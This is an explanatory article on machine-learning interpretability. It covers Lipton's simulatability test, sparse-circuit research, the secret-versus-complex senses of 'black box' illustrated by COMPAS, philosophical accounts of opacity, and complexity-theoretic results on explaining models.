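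They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it, freezing every other part of the network at its average value. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary ("dense") models that predicted code equally well.

In one task, a circuit with 12 nodes and nine connections closes quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later part of the network uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. A person could do the arithmetic for one quotation mark in a few minutes.

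Another circuit detects whether a list is nested inside another list, which determines how many brackets must close it. It detects opening brackets, averages the signal over all the preceding text and checks whether the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues used their knowledge of the circuit to predict, without calculating the whole model's output, that this method would fail on long lists, because two opening brackets among 20 tokens give the same average as one among 10. When they tried long nested lists, the full model made the predicted mistake, as did dense models of similar ability.

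In each case, a person can run only the part of the model that handles one narrow task. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses only nine of them. The whole model is still far too big to run by hand. With ten million non-zero weights, one token would take about three years, or most of a year if the person also skipped neurons that output zero.

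Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took one researcher about a day per circuit. They also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect them to reach the level of the best models.

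Gao and colleagues tried to get around this by linking a sparse model to an existing dense one with trained "bridges" that translate between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to transfer the change, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. The sparse circuit is again an approximation of what the dense model computes, and they call these results preliminary.

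### Work from 2026

A small circuit describes what some weights do for one task, but the same weights may do other things in other tasks. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether a short description can specify when a single weight matters across all kinds of text. They set the weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a rule describing those places. To pass, a rule had to account for at least three quarters of the weight's effect, apply to no more than half of the text, and keep working on new text.

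In Gao and colleagues' sparse model, about 15 percent of the non-zero weights had a rule that reliably passed. In Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model, 0.4 percent did. Sparse training helps a lot, but most non-zero weights still have no such rule. Even a rule that passes describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the calculation. This is partial progress towards decomposability, and it leaves the number of operations unchanged.

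A method from the company Goodfire could reduce the work for each prediction. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits every weight matrix of a small language model into a sum of simple pieces. Each piece reads one pattern from its input and writes one pattern to its output. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, a full matrix takes a million multiplications and a single piece about 2,000. The training aims to find pieces such that only a few matter for any given input. It also tests whether the model's output is preserved when an adversary removes the most damaging combination of the other pieces it can find.

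Bushnaq and colleagues used the pieces to trace how the model chooses between "his" and "her" and how it closes brackets. They also rewrote by hand the part that predicts words for emotions, which changed the model's behaviour as they had intended. But the model has 67 million parameters, so a person could take around 20 years to run all of it for one token. The selected pieces approximate the model for one input at a time, and somebody first has to find out which pieces that input needs. Multiplying through even ten pieces of a matrix of the size above would take more than a day.

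Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, have since applied a similar method to Qwen-3-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters. They recovered the mechanism the model uses on a standard test, in which it must work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. People can now read this part of the model, but running the whole model by hand would take a person about 2,500 years per token.

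Most detailed circuit analyses still concern small models, narrow tasks or artificial benchmarks, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026). Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what people know about how they work may widen as models grow. Better tools may find shorter procedures inside larger networks, but Gao and colleagues allow that capable language models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. In that case, even a complete and correct account of such a network would be too long for a person to work through.

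## Two meanings of black box: secret and too complex

Lipton informally defines transparency as the opposite of opacity, or "blackbox-ness", but doesn't explain what makes a model opaque. People call a model a black box when its owner keeps it secret, and also when anyone can download it but it is too complex for anyone to follow. A company can end the secrecy by publishing the model, but that doesn't make the model less complex.

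### From radar parts to machine learning

The term "black box" became popular through radar research in the Second World War, when engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology housed amplifiers, receivers and filters in black-speckled cases. In a 1942 letter, the mathematician Norbert Wiener described a method in which engineers specify what an instrument does between its terminals before anyone considers what is in the box.

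W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), devoted a chapter of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) to black boxes. He imagined an experimenter who flips the switches and presses the buttons of a sealed alien device and records what happens. With enough records, the experimenter can predict what the device will do but still doesn't know how it works. Claude Shannon had shown that indefinitely many internal structures can produce the same behaviour in an electrical network, so the experimenter can't work out the device's structure from the records alone. The two small networks for the medical tests, for example, give the same four answers with different hidden units.

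Engineers often treat a system as a black box by choice. Software testers, for example, do "black-box testing" on programs whose code they could read. In machine learning, the term became a complaint, because people want to know how the model works and can't find out. But the engineers' picture of visible inputs and outputs with a hidden middle fits a secret model better than a complex one, because someone who runs a neural network on their own computer can print out every number in the middle.

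### Secrecy, skill and scale

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell identified three sources of opacity:

- Companies and governments keep algorithms secret on purpose.
- Most people lack the technical skill to read code or follow a model's mathematics.
- Machine-learning models can be so large and complex that even experts with full access can't follow them.

The spam filter with 10,000 word counts could be opaque in all three ways. Its owner may hide the weights from spammers, most users couldn't read the code, and the engineer who wrote it couldn't work out the score of a long email by hand in reasonable time.

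Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* defines a black box as either "a function that is too complicated for any human to comprehend" or a proprietary one, and some models are both. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) repeats this definition. The definition leaves out models that are opaque only because the reader lacks the skill to understand them. That makes sense for classifying models, but a defendant who can't read a formula gains little from seeing it.

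Lipton's simulatability test concerns only complexity, because it assumes that the person simulating the model already has its parameters. A secret model can therefore be simulatable for its owner's employees but not for anyone else.

Rudin notes that the two kinds of black box cause different problems. People can see which variables a complicated but public model uses and can analyse its parts, whereas they may not even be able to send test cases to a simple but secret one. A company that wants to protect its model also has a reason to make it more complicated than necessary, because a simple model is easy to copy. For example, if outsiders can query a secret linear model with five features and see its exact output, they need only six queries to copy it. Setting every feature to zero reveals the constant, and then setting one feature at a time to 1 reveals each weight.

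### One case of each combination

| | Short enough to run by hand | Too long to run by hand |
|---|---|---|
| **Public** | Rudin's published score for rearrest | Kimi K2.6 |
| **Secret** | COMPAS, probably | GPT-4 |

The published score predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. It has five yes/no items about age and earlier arrests, each worth one point or minus one. Totals range from −1 (an 11.9 percent risk) to 4 (a 95.3 percent risk). A lawyer could check a client's score in under a minute.

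When OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose the model's size or architecture. Outsiders could only send it text and read the answers, much like the experimenter with Ashby's sealed device. If OpenAI published the weights, GPT-4 would move to the top row with Kimi K2.6, among the models that anyone can download but nobody can run by hand.

Publishing a model's weights still helps researchers study it. Cao and colleagues could study a mechanism inside Qwen-3-8B because its weights are public, and nobody outside OpenAI can do the same for GPT-4. But access to the weights is not enough to understand a model. In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford criticize equating the ability to see a system with the ability to know how it works and govern it.

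### How simple is COMPAS?

COMPAS is a commercial tool that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. American courts use it when deciding on bail, sentences and parole. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, it labels scores up to 4 "low" and scores of 8 and above "high", and its 137 questions include whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. Experts designed COMPAS without any standard machine-learning algorithm.

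Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, describe the length of the COMPAS calculation and its secrecy as separate problems. Its length makes typing errors more likely. Because the calculation is secret, defendants can't check their own scores, and some have received wrong scores based on incorrect criminal records.

The calculation itself may be short. The company's documentation gives this formula for the risk of violent reoffending:

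score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

The weights are secret, and the company hasn't published how it calculates the last three terms, which are subscales based on 26 questionnaire items. If each subscale is also a weighted sum, the whole score takes about 62 operations, or five minutes at five seconds each. Anyone who had the weights could then easily simulate COMPAS.

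This structure may also explain a dispute about the number of inputs. Equivant, the company that owns COMPAS, denies in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk score has 137 inputs. It says most of the questions concern a defendant's needs and don't affect the score. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the company counts six inputs. The figure of 137 seems to be the number of questions on the form, while six is close to the number of terms in the final sum.

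Rudin and colleagues found a way to test the documentation without knowing the weights. In the documented formula, only age and age at first arrest lower the score. For people arrested for the first time, these two ages are the same, and those who also have the lowest possible subscale values should have the lowest possible score for their age. If the formula is correct, a plot of everyone's score against age should have a straight lower edge.

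"The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction" uses records from Broward County, Florida, to estimate how COMPAS, a proprietary risk score, depends on age. When the scores are plotted against age, the lowest scores at each age form a curve. The paper estimates that ten more years lower the score for general reoffending by 0.56 for a person in their twenties but by only 0.21 for a person over 50. This estimate couldn't be confirmed, because only the company that makes COMPAS knows the real calculation. The records also had none of the answers to the 22 questions about work, education and drug use.

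The curve matters for a well-known 2016 analysis of COMPAS scores from the same county, in which the news organization ProPublica concluded that Black defendants received higher scores even after adjustment for criminal history and sex. Its regression assumed a straight-line effect of age. If the real effect is curved, the regression can wrongly attribute part of it to features that correlate with age, as race does in these records. The same thing happened with irrelevant features in Lundberg and colleagues' experiment, where BMI had a U-shaped effect. Rudin and colleagues conclude that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race, which is weaker than showing that it doesn't. Anyone with the formula and weights could see whether race enters the calculation directly, but would still have to check whether questions about jobs act as a stand-in for it.

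Not everyone accepts that COMPAS is simple. Gerd Gigerenzer points out in *Psychological AI* that outsiders don't know whether it is a linear regression or something else, because it is proprietary. The curved edge is some evidence against a purely linear formula, but a formula that adds one curve to a few other terms would still be short.

### What the secrecy buys

Secrecy might be worth accepting if it led to better predictions. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) found that a linear model with two features performed almost as well as COMPAS. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* gives the features as age and total number of previous convictions. Dressel and Farid also recruited 400 people online and showed each one 50 short descriptions of real defendants. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*,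 by Lin and colleagues, reports that the participants' predictions were 62 percent accurate, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS.

The result suggests that a court could replace COMPAS with a public model and lose little accuracy, though Equivant objected that the study lacked an independent sample for validation. The result doesn't show that COMPAS works like the two-feature model, because two models can be equally accurate and make mistakes about different people.

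Rudin and colleagues acknowledge the usual argument for trade secrets, which is that the company spent years on research and that firms may not do such work if competitors can copy the result. They reply that academics have always been willing to work on problems in criminal justice, and that equally accurate public models already exist.

Another argument is that people would learn to game a public model. Rudin answers that people can improve their scores on a well-designed model only by improving what the model measures. Credit scores don't always meet this standard, since borrowers can raise theirs by asking for higher credit limits. But gaming seems a minor worry for the two-feature model, because defendants can't change their age or past convictions.

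Secrecy also makes it harder to learn from failures. During the California wildfires of 2018, Google showed air-quality ratings from a proprietary model by the company BreezoMeter. The model rated the air ideal for outdoor activities while several other models rated it dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars. Rudin writes that the public will never find out what went wrong.

### Opacity relative to a person

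Whether a model is secret depends on the person, since Equivant's employees can look up weights that defendants can't. Greif notes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that writers on AI sometimes treat opacity as a property of the system and sometimes as a matter of what people are in a position to know.

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, defines opacity relative to a person. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if they don't then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. Roughly, these are the elements that matter for justifying the result. Which ones count depends on the process and the person. For example, one mathematician may regard a step in a proof as part of the justification, while another finds it too trivial to matter. A process is *essentially* opaque to a person if the person's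 nature makes it impossible for them to know all the relevant elements.

COMPAS is opaque to defendants, but not essentially opaque, because the company could show them the formula. A formula that someone can't yet read but could learn to read isn't essentially opaque to them either. Kimi K2.6 is essentially opaque to everyone if its individual calculations count as relevant, because nobody lives long enough to go through them. Humphreys had scientific simulations in mind, which are often so fast and complex that no person or group can reproduce or understand the process in practice.

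In Humphreys's terms, a person who has simulated a model's prediction knows all the calculations behind it. Whether the model is still opaque to them depends on what else is relevant. The linear model with features V1 to V5 isn't opaque if only the arithmetic matters, but it is if a doctor needs to know what was measured. Simulatability also has a stricter time limit than Humphreys's test for essential opacity. A person could finish the spam filter's 28-hour calculation, so the filter isn't essentially opaque, even though it fails Lipton's test for most purposes.

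### Creel's three kinds of transparency

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel (2020) sets aside opacity caused by secrecy or lack of skill and asks what can remain opaque to experts with full access. Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency, and an expert can have any one of them without the others.

Functional transparency means knowing which algorithm a program carries out, that is, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Climate models often lack it because programmers add patches that make the model work but have no basis in theory. These patches can change what the model computes in ways nobody intended.

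Structural transparency means knowing how the code carries out the algorithm. Cosmologists working on the Dark Energy Survey, which maps galaxies, calculated the same function with two standard software packages and compared the results. The comparison uncovered coding errors that other users hadn't noticed, even though those users may have known what the software was supposed to compute.

Run transparency means knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular machine with particular data. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a telescope carried by a balloon, and reading the code would not reveal the error. A wrong entry in a defendant's criminal record is also a problem with one run of the program.

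Creel discusses simulatability under structural transparency and considers it an improvement on an idea of Humphreys's. In 2004 Humphreys suggested that a computation would become transparent if someone slowed it down until a person could examine each step. Creel replies that speed isn't the obstacle, because programs can leave records for people to read afterwards. A long program would still take more than a lifetime to check, and Lipton's definition rules out such programs by requiring that a person can work through the model in "reasonable time".

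The other half of Lipton's definition is that a person can contemplate the entire model at once. Creel treats this as a different form of transparency from the first half, closer to the functional kind.

Creel also objects that following one input to its output doesn't make a whole model transparent. A complex program might have a single easy path, such as one that immediately prints an error message. Lipton's wording leaves open whether a person must be able to run the model on one input or on all of them. For a linear model this makes little difference, since every input goes through the same sum, but a large decision tree may have a few short paths and many long ones.

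A neural network with public weights can have one kind of transparency and lack another. With the weights and an image, an expert could in principle trace every unit's response and predict how the network will classify the image. They would still not know why the network classified it correctly or how much each unit contributed. Creel concludes that such a network lacks functional transparency, even though nothing about it is secret.

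Simulatability doesn't provide run transparency by itself, but it can help people find errors. If a lawyer calculates a client's score from the correct record and the result differs from the score the court's computer produced, one of the two calculations or its data must be wrong.

### Human brains as black boxes

People compared the brain to a sealed box long before anyone worried about deep learning. In a 1944 letter to Norbert Wiener, the psychologist Edwin Boring described the brain as a mysterious box with knobs on it.

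Lipton points out a contradiction in some papers that treat people as interpretable because they can explain their decisions. He notes that humans have none of the three forms of transparency. Nobody can step through a judge's brain, say what each part of it means or prove that legal training leads every student to the same judgement. People's explanations are post-hoc and probably don't show how the brain reached a decision, since the process that explains a decision may be separate from the one that made it. Anyone who calls people interpretable because of these explanations should also allow that a neural network could be interpretable through post-hoc explanation.

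People are also partly opaque to themselves. An essay on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) applies Humphreys's term to self-knowledge, since people cannot access many of the processes in their own brains, even when they can track the inputs and outputs.

Lipton warns that the demand for transparent models may simply reflect an institution's bias against new methods. He doesn't go so far as to call the demand a double standard, though it may look like one when a judge's or doctor's word is accepted.

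Developers can often build a transparent model, which is a reason to demand transparency from models even though nobody can build a transparent judge. For certain high-stakes decisions, Rudin suggests forbidding black boxes wherever an interpretable model performs equally well, so the rule would not reduce accuracy. Rudin's weaker proposal would only require organizations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Neither proposal would forbid a complex model that performed better than interpretable ones, so both avoid Lipton's worry about ruling out systems that surpass people.

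COMPAS had assessed more than a million offenders by 2018, according to Chicago Policy Review, so a single mistake in its formula could affect far more people than one judge's bad habit. A judge can also consider facts that aren't in the database, such as unusually serious circumstances of a crime. Rudin argues that it is hard for judges to combine such facts with a black-box score, because they can't tell what the score already includes. For example, the COMPAS score doesn't include the seriousness of the current crime, and some judges may not know that.

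The unreliability of human explanations is also a weak reason to trust similar explanations from machines. When college admissions officers give reasons that don't fit their decisions, people usually examine the decisions more closely.

The comparison with brains concerns only complexity. A judge can't reveal the workings of their own brain because nobody knows them, whereas Equivant knows the weights in COMPAS and chooses not to publish them. A closer human parallel to COMPAS would be a judge who used a written formula to decide on bail and refused to show it to the defendant.

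## Whether running a model amounts to understanding it

People who ask for a transparent model usually want to understand it, but Lipton's test is whether they can carry out its calculations in reasonable time. A person might run a model correctly without understanding it, or might understand a method that would take weeks to run by hand.

### Understanding a method that takes too long to run

In *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, Matthew Barnett objects to the test with the example of Monte Carlo tree search, a method game-playing programs use to choose moves. The program plays out many partly random games from the current position, records which first moves tend to win, and gradually concentrates on the most promising ones. Anyone who knows the game can learn this method in an hour. But if the program plays 1,000 games of 200 moves each before it chooses, a person taking five seconds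 per move would need more than 11 days to make the same choice. The method therefore fails the test for any ordinary game.

This example is the basis for Barnett's claim that a simulatable model can be at most as capable as a human. The claim holds for a person who has the model in front of them, but it doesn't limit how far the model can outperform people who don't have it. A neurologist who adds up the points of a seizure score predicts exactly as well as the score does, even if no neurologist predicted that well before.

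Barnett suggests dividing simulatability into two kinds. A model has *decision simulatability* if a person can step through its procedure and reach the same output for any input. It has *theory simulatability* if it passes the blank-paper test, as the rotation procedure for modular addition did. This test has no time limit. Tree search passes it, but a large image classifier fails because nobody could memorize its weights, and without them the person wouldn't know what to do next.

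One reader of the essay objected that a large decision tree also fails the blank-paper test, since nobody could remember all its questions. Barnett agreed that large trees fail and are much less interpretable than small ones. Another reader argued that neural networks pass if the person taking the test has the training data, because that person could learn the training algorithm and rebuild the network on paper. Barnett replied that this would make the training procedure transparent, not the model.

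A third objection was that a person with enough paper can run any program, so the real distinction must be how far someone can compress the model. The usual measure of compression is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the same output. But a short program may exist and be too hard to find, or take too long to run. The same reader therefore proposed a measure called Kt, which also counts running time:

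Kt = the smallest value of (length of the program + log of its running time)

With lengths in bits and base-2 logarithms, doubling the running time adds only 1 to the total. The 64 billion operations behind one token from Kimi K2.6 would add about 36, while its trillion parameters would add trillions unless somebody found a shorter description of them. On this measure, big networks are opaque because they have so many unexplained parameters, and hardly at all because of the amount of arithmetic. Barnett agreed that the blank-paper test resembles compressibility but wasn't sure the two were the same.

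The distinction also affects Lipton's worry that some arguments against black boxes would rule out any model that can surpass people. A strict time limit on simulating a model would rule out many such models, including tree search. Requiring people to understand the method would allow tree search, since programmers understand search programs that easily beat them, but it would still exclude today's large language models, whose methods nobody can write down from scratch.

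### Running a model without understanding it

Räz draws on two of the tests that philosophers of science have proposed for whether someone grasps a model. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski ask whether the person can reason about the model, manipulate it and say what would have happened under other conditions. De Regt and Dieks ask whether the person can anticipate the model's consequences in outline, without calculating. A person who has run a model on one input may fail both tests.

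With only 40 repetitions, the rule "replace x with 3.9 × x × (1 − x)" passes both parts of Lipton's definition, because it has one parameter and a person with a calculator can finish in ten minutes. But two starting values that differ only in the sixth decimal place usually lead to unrelated results, so a person who has worked through one still can't guess the result of the other. *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* makes the same point about small models in general. A nonlinear model with a single parameter can produce anything from a straight line to the outline of an elephant, which makes the parameter very hard to interpret.

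Similarly, participants in Slack and colleagues' experiment could often run a small neural network by hand but not say how a change in the input would affect the output.

Running a model once shows only what it predicts for one input. A rejected loan applicant, for example, can't learn from that prediction what they would have to change to get the loan. They could run the model again on altered applications, but there may be far too many to try.

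### Comparing models by how hard other questions are

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, used this idea to compare types of model. They call one type more interpretable than another, with respect to a given question, if the question is easier for a computer to answer. Their example is a journal that uses a model to accept or reject papers, and the author of a rejected paper might ask:

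- What is the smallest change that would have got the paper accepted?
- What is the smallest set of the paper's features that guaranteed its rejection, whatever the rest of it was like?
- Of all possible papers that share certain features with this one, how many would the model accept?

They restricted themselves to models with yes/no inputs and outputs. Their linear model is the perceptron, which answers "yes" if a weighted sum plus a constant is at least zero. Take one with weights 3, −2 and 1 and a constant of −1:

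z = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ − 1

For the input (1, 0, 1), z = 3 − 0 + 1 − 1 = 3, so the answer is "yes". With three features there are only eight possible inputs:

| Input | z | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | −1 | no |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | yes |
| (0, 1, 0) | −3 | no |
| (0, 1, 1) | −2 | no |
| (1, 0, 0) | 2 | yes |
| **(1, 0, 1)** | **3** | **yes** |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0 | yes |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | yes |

Changing any one feature of (1, 0, 1) leaves the answer at "yes". Changing the first two gives (0, 1, 1), where the answer is "no", so the smallest change that alters the answer flips two features. The first feature alone guarantees the answer, because all four inputs that start with 1 get a "yes". The second and third features together also guarantee it, since (0, 0, 1) gets a "yes" too, but neither does alone. Five of the eight inputs get a "yes".

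With 20 features there would be more than a million inputs, but for a perceptron the first two questions have a shortcut. It uses how far the sum z would fall if each feature flipped, which here is 3, 2 and 1. Flipping the features in order, starting with the biggest fall, finds the smallest change. The first flip takes z from 3 to 0, which still counts as "yes", and the second takes it to −2, which doesn't. Fixing the features with the biggest falls and assuming the worst about the others finds the smallest set that guarantees the answer. If only the first feature stays fixed, the other two can lower z by at most 2 + 1 = 3, so the answer remains "yes".

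Barceló and colleagues compared perceptrons with ReLU networks and with decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that branches can rejoin. They also considered a fourth question, whether a given set of features guarantees the answer.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can k or fewer changes alter the answer? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
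| Do some k or fewer features guarantee it? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Do these particular features guarantee it? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the other features give a "yes"? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The other entries are classes of problems for which nobody knows such a method:

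- For a problem in NP, anyone who receives a correct solution can check it quickly, though finding it may be hard. The NP-complete problems are the hardest of these, and a polynomial method for one would work for all.
- For a problem in coNP, one can quickly check a counterexample. To refute the claim that certain features guarantee the answer, one input that breaks the guarantee is enough.
- Problems in Σ₂ᵖ would still require a search even if a machine solved every NP problem instantly. To find the smallest guarantee in a network, one has to search through sets of features, and merely checking one set is already coNP-complete.
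- Problems in #P ask how many solutions there are, not just whether there is one.

Decision diagrams are easier than networks for all four questions, provided these complexity classes differ. Perceptrons are easier than networks for the first three. Neither simpler type is easier overall, since finding the smallest guarantee is easier for perceptrons and counting is easier for decision diagrams.

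Even for counting, perceptrons have an advantage over networks that the table does not show. If the weights are small whole numbers, one can count combinations by adding one feature at a time and tracking how many combinations reach each total. The seizure score 2HELPS2B has five findings worth one point and one worth two. The numbers of combinations for totals from 0 to 7 are 1, 5, 11, 15, 15, 11, 5 and 1, so 47 of the 64 combinations score at least 3 points. This counts every combination equally, including some that no patient has. For perceptrons with arbitrary weights, a fast method can approximate the count to any desired accuracy. Under standard assumptions, no such method exists for networks.

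### An easy network with a hard question

To prove that the first question is NP-complete for networks, Barceló and colleagues used vertex cover, a problem already known to be NP-complete. In a map of towns connected by roads, suppose an inspector in a town can watch every road that leaves it. The problem is to find the smallest number of inspectors who can watch all the roads.

A network can check a proposed placement. Let xᵢ be 1 if town i has an inspector and 0 otherwise. For each road between towns i and j, the network has one hidden unit:

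h = max(0, 1 − xᵢ − xⱼ)

Each hidden unit is 1 if nobody is watching its road and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the hidden units, negates the sum, and outputs "yes" if the result is at least zero, which happens only when every road is watched. With no inspectors, the output is "no". The smallest change that turns it into "yes" is therefore the smallest set of inspectors that covers every road, so a fast method for finding the smallest change that flips any network's output would also solve vertex cover.

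For 20 towns and 30 roads, the network takes about 120 operations, or ten minutes by hand, and each hidden unit has a plain meaning. The network is therefore both simulatable and decomposable. But there are 184,756 ways to place ten inspectors in 20 towns, and a person would need more than three years to run the network on all of them. A computer could do this in moments for such a small map, though no known method is always fast for large ones.

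The theory therefore measures something different from Lipton's test, and a model can be easy by either measure and hard by the other. The spam filter with 10,000 word counts is a linear model, so a computer can quickly find the smallest change that would get an email through, but a person can't work out the score of a long email in reasonable time. The theory also compares whole families of models by how the work grows with size, so it doesn't rank two particular models. Anyone can answer all four questions about the two-unit network for the medical tests by looking at its four inputs. These results are therefore compatible with Lipton's point that a compact network can be more transparent than a huge linear model.

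Barceló and colleagues describe their work as a test of whether a formal notion of interpretability matches common beliefs about models. They note that the comparison depends on which questions one picks, and they don't claim to have found the right definition of interpretability.

### Deep and shallow networks

The classes in the table don't distinguish deep networks from shallow ones, because the questions are already hard for networks with only a few layers. To compare the two, Barceló and colleagues used parameterized complexity, which treats the number of allowed changes, k, separately from model size.

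Two NP-complete map problems show why this matters. Finding a vertex cover with at most k inspectors takes about 2ᵏ steps multiplied by the size of the map. With k = 10, this is roughly a thousand times the size, which is manageable even for a big map. The clique problem is to find k towns that all have direct roads to one another. Most researchers believe that no method for it keeps the effect of k separate from the size of the map in this way, and that a small k is therefore not enough to make it manageable.

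Researchers sort the harder problems of this kind into levels. Barceló and colleagues used levels defined by circuits of majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1, with deeper circuits at higher levels. They proved that, for networks with 3t + 3 layers, the smallest-change question is at least as hard as any problem at level t and lies within level 3t + 7.

With t = 1, this places the question for 6-layer networks within level 10. With t = 11, it makes the question for 36-layer networks at least as hard as level 11. If level 11 contains harder problems than level 10, the question is harder for 36 layers than for 6. The proof applies to networks whose weights don't have too many digits. It can't show whether the question is harder for 12 layers than for 6, because its upper and lower limits on difficulty are too far apart.

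### Explaining every prediction at once

The questions so far concern one prediction. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, asked corresponding questions about a whole model, such as which features one needs to know to determine the model's answer for every possible input.

In the small perceptron, the first feature was enough to explain the answer for (1, 0, 1), but no feature is dispensable for the model as a whole. Each one changes the answer for some input. In a bigger linear model, it can be very hard to tell whether a feature ever does this. Suppose a model answers "yes" if

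14a + 23b + 35c + 41d + e ≥ 75

where each letter is 0 or 1. The feature e can matter only if the other terms add up to exactly 74. No combination does (the closest totals are 72 and 76), so e never affects any answer, even though its weight isn't zero. If the threshold were 73, e would matter, because 14 + 23 + 35 = 72. Deciding whether some of a list of numbers add up to a given total is a well-known hard problem called subset sum, and Bassan and colleagues used it to prove that the question is hard for linear models. With 40 other features, there would be about a trillion combinations.

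Their results for the smallest sufficient set of features reverse the usual picture of linear models:

| Type of model | For one prediction | For every prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Decision diagrams | NP-complete | polynomial |
| Perceptrons | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Neural networks | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

For decision diagrams and networks, explaining the whole model is easier than explaining one prediction, because a whole model has only one minimal set. That set contains every feature that can ever change an answer, so one can test the features one by one instead of searching through sets. A single prediction can have an enormous number of minimal sets, and even the perceptron's answer for (1, 0, 1) had two.

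Perceptrons and networks fall in the same class for this question about every prediction, so hidden layers don't make the question harder in the theory's sense. This partly supports Lipton's doubts about ranking linear models above networks. Räz argued that linear models are easy to grasp as a whole because the same change in a feature has the same effect everywhere. That argument is compatible with this result because it concerns models with numerical outputs. In the model above, e always adds 1 to the sum, but once a threshold turns the sum into "yes" or "no", the effect of e depends on all the other features.

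### Unnecessary questions in decision trees

Someone who runs a decision tree can easily explain its prediction by listing the answers along the path. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) showed that this list can be far longer than necessary. In one of the paper's examples, a tree predicts whether people will play tennis. On a humid, overcast day, the path includes both humidity and cloud cover, but the tree makes the same prediction for every overcast day, whatever the humidity.

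Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) give a simple proof in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* that a path can be arbitrarily many times longer than the explanation needs to be. For example, an alarm might go off if any of ten sensors detects smoke. A tree must check the sensors one at a time and can stop once one detects smoke. Whatever the order, one path has nine "no" answers followed by a "yes". The tenth sensor is enough to explain the alarm, so the other nine answers are irrelevant. With m sensors, the path is m times as long as the explanation. Better training cannot avoid this, because every correct tree for this rule has such a path.

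Real trees have the same problem. Izza and colleagues found unnecessary questions in between 55 and 75 percent of the paths in published trees from algorithms that search for optimal, sparse trees. One path in a tree from the GOSDT family of methods used five features when two were enough. In the 2020 experiments, paths with unnecessary questions covered up to 98 percent of possible inputs for some trees.

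A computer can quickly remove the unnecessary questions. It takes each feature on the path in turn, lets it have any value, and checks whether the tree could now reach a different answer. If not, it drops the feature. The result is minimal, meaning that no remaining feature can be dropped, but it isn't always the shortest explanation. The second and third features of the perceptron are also a minimal explanation, although the first feature alone is shorter. Finding the shortest explanation for a tree is the NP-complete problem in Barceló and colleagues' table.

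Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means having short explanations. They warn that a doctor who reads a whole path may be distracted from the symptoms that determined the diagnosis. The path is an accurate record of what the tree did, and simulation provides exactly that record. But a person who has correctly followed all ten steps for the smoke alarm may still believe that the nine "no" answers affected the result.

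Rule lists are worse in this respect. *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) includes them, along with random forests, among the models for which finding even one minimal explanation is computationally hard. Yet a person can run a short rule list about as easily as a small tree.

### Recent extensions

Researchers have since applied these methods to more types of model. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) studies decision trees, rule sets and rule lists, whose workings are fully open, to determine which explanation tasks remain manageable as the models grow. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) covers the additive models that Lou and colleagues recommended, and *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) covers combinations of models.

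Accepting a weaker guarantee can make explanations harder to find. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) describes earlier work by Arenas and colleagues on decision trees. Finding a minimal set of features that fully guarantees the answer takes polynomial time, but finding one with a probabilistic guarantee, such as making the answer 95 percent likely, is NP-hard.

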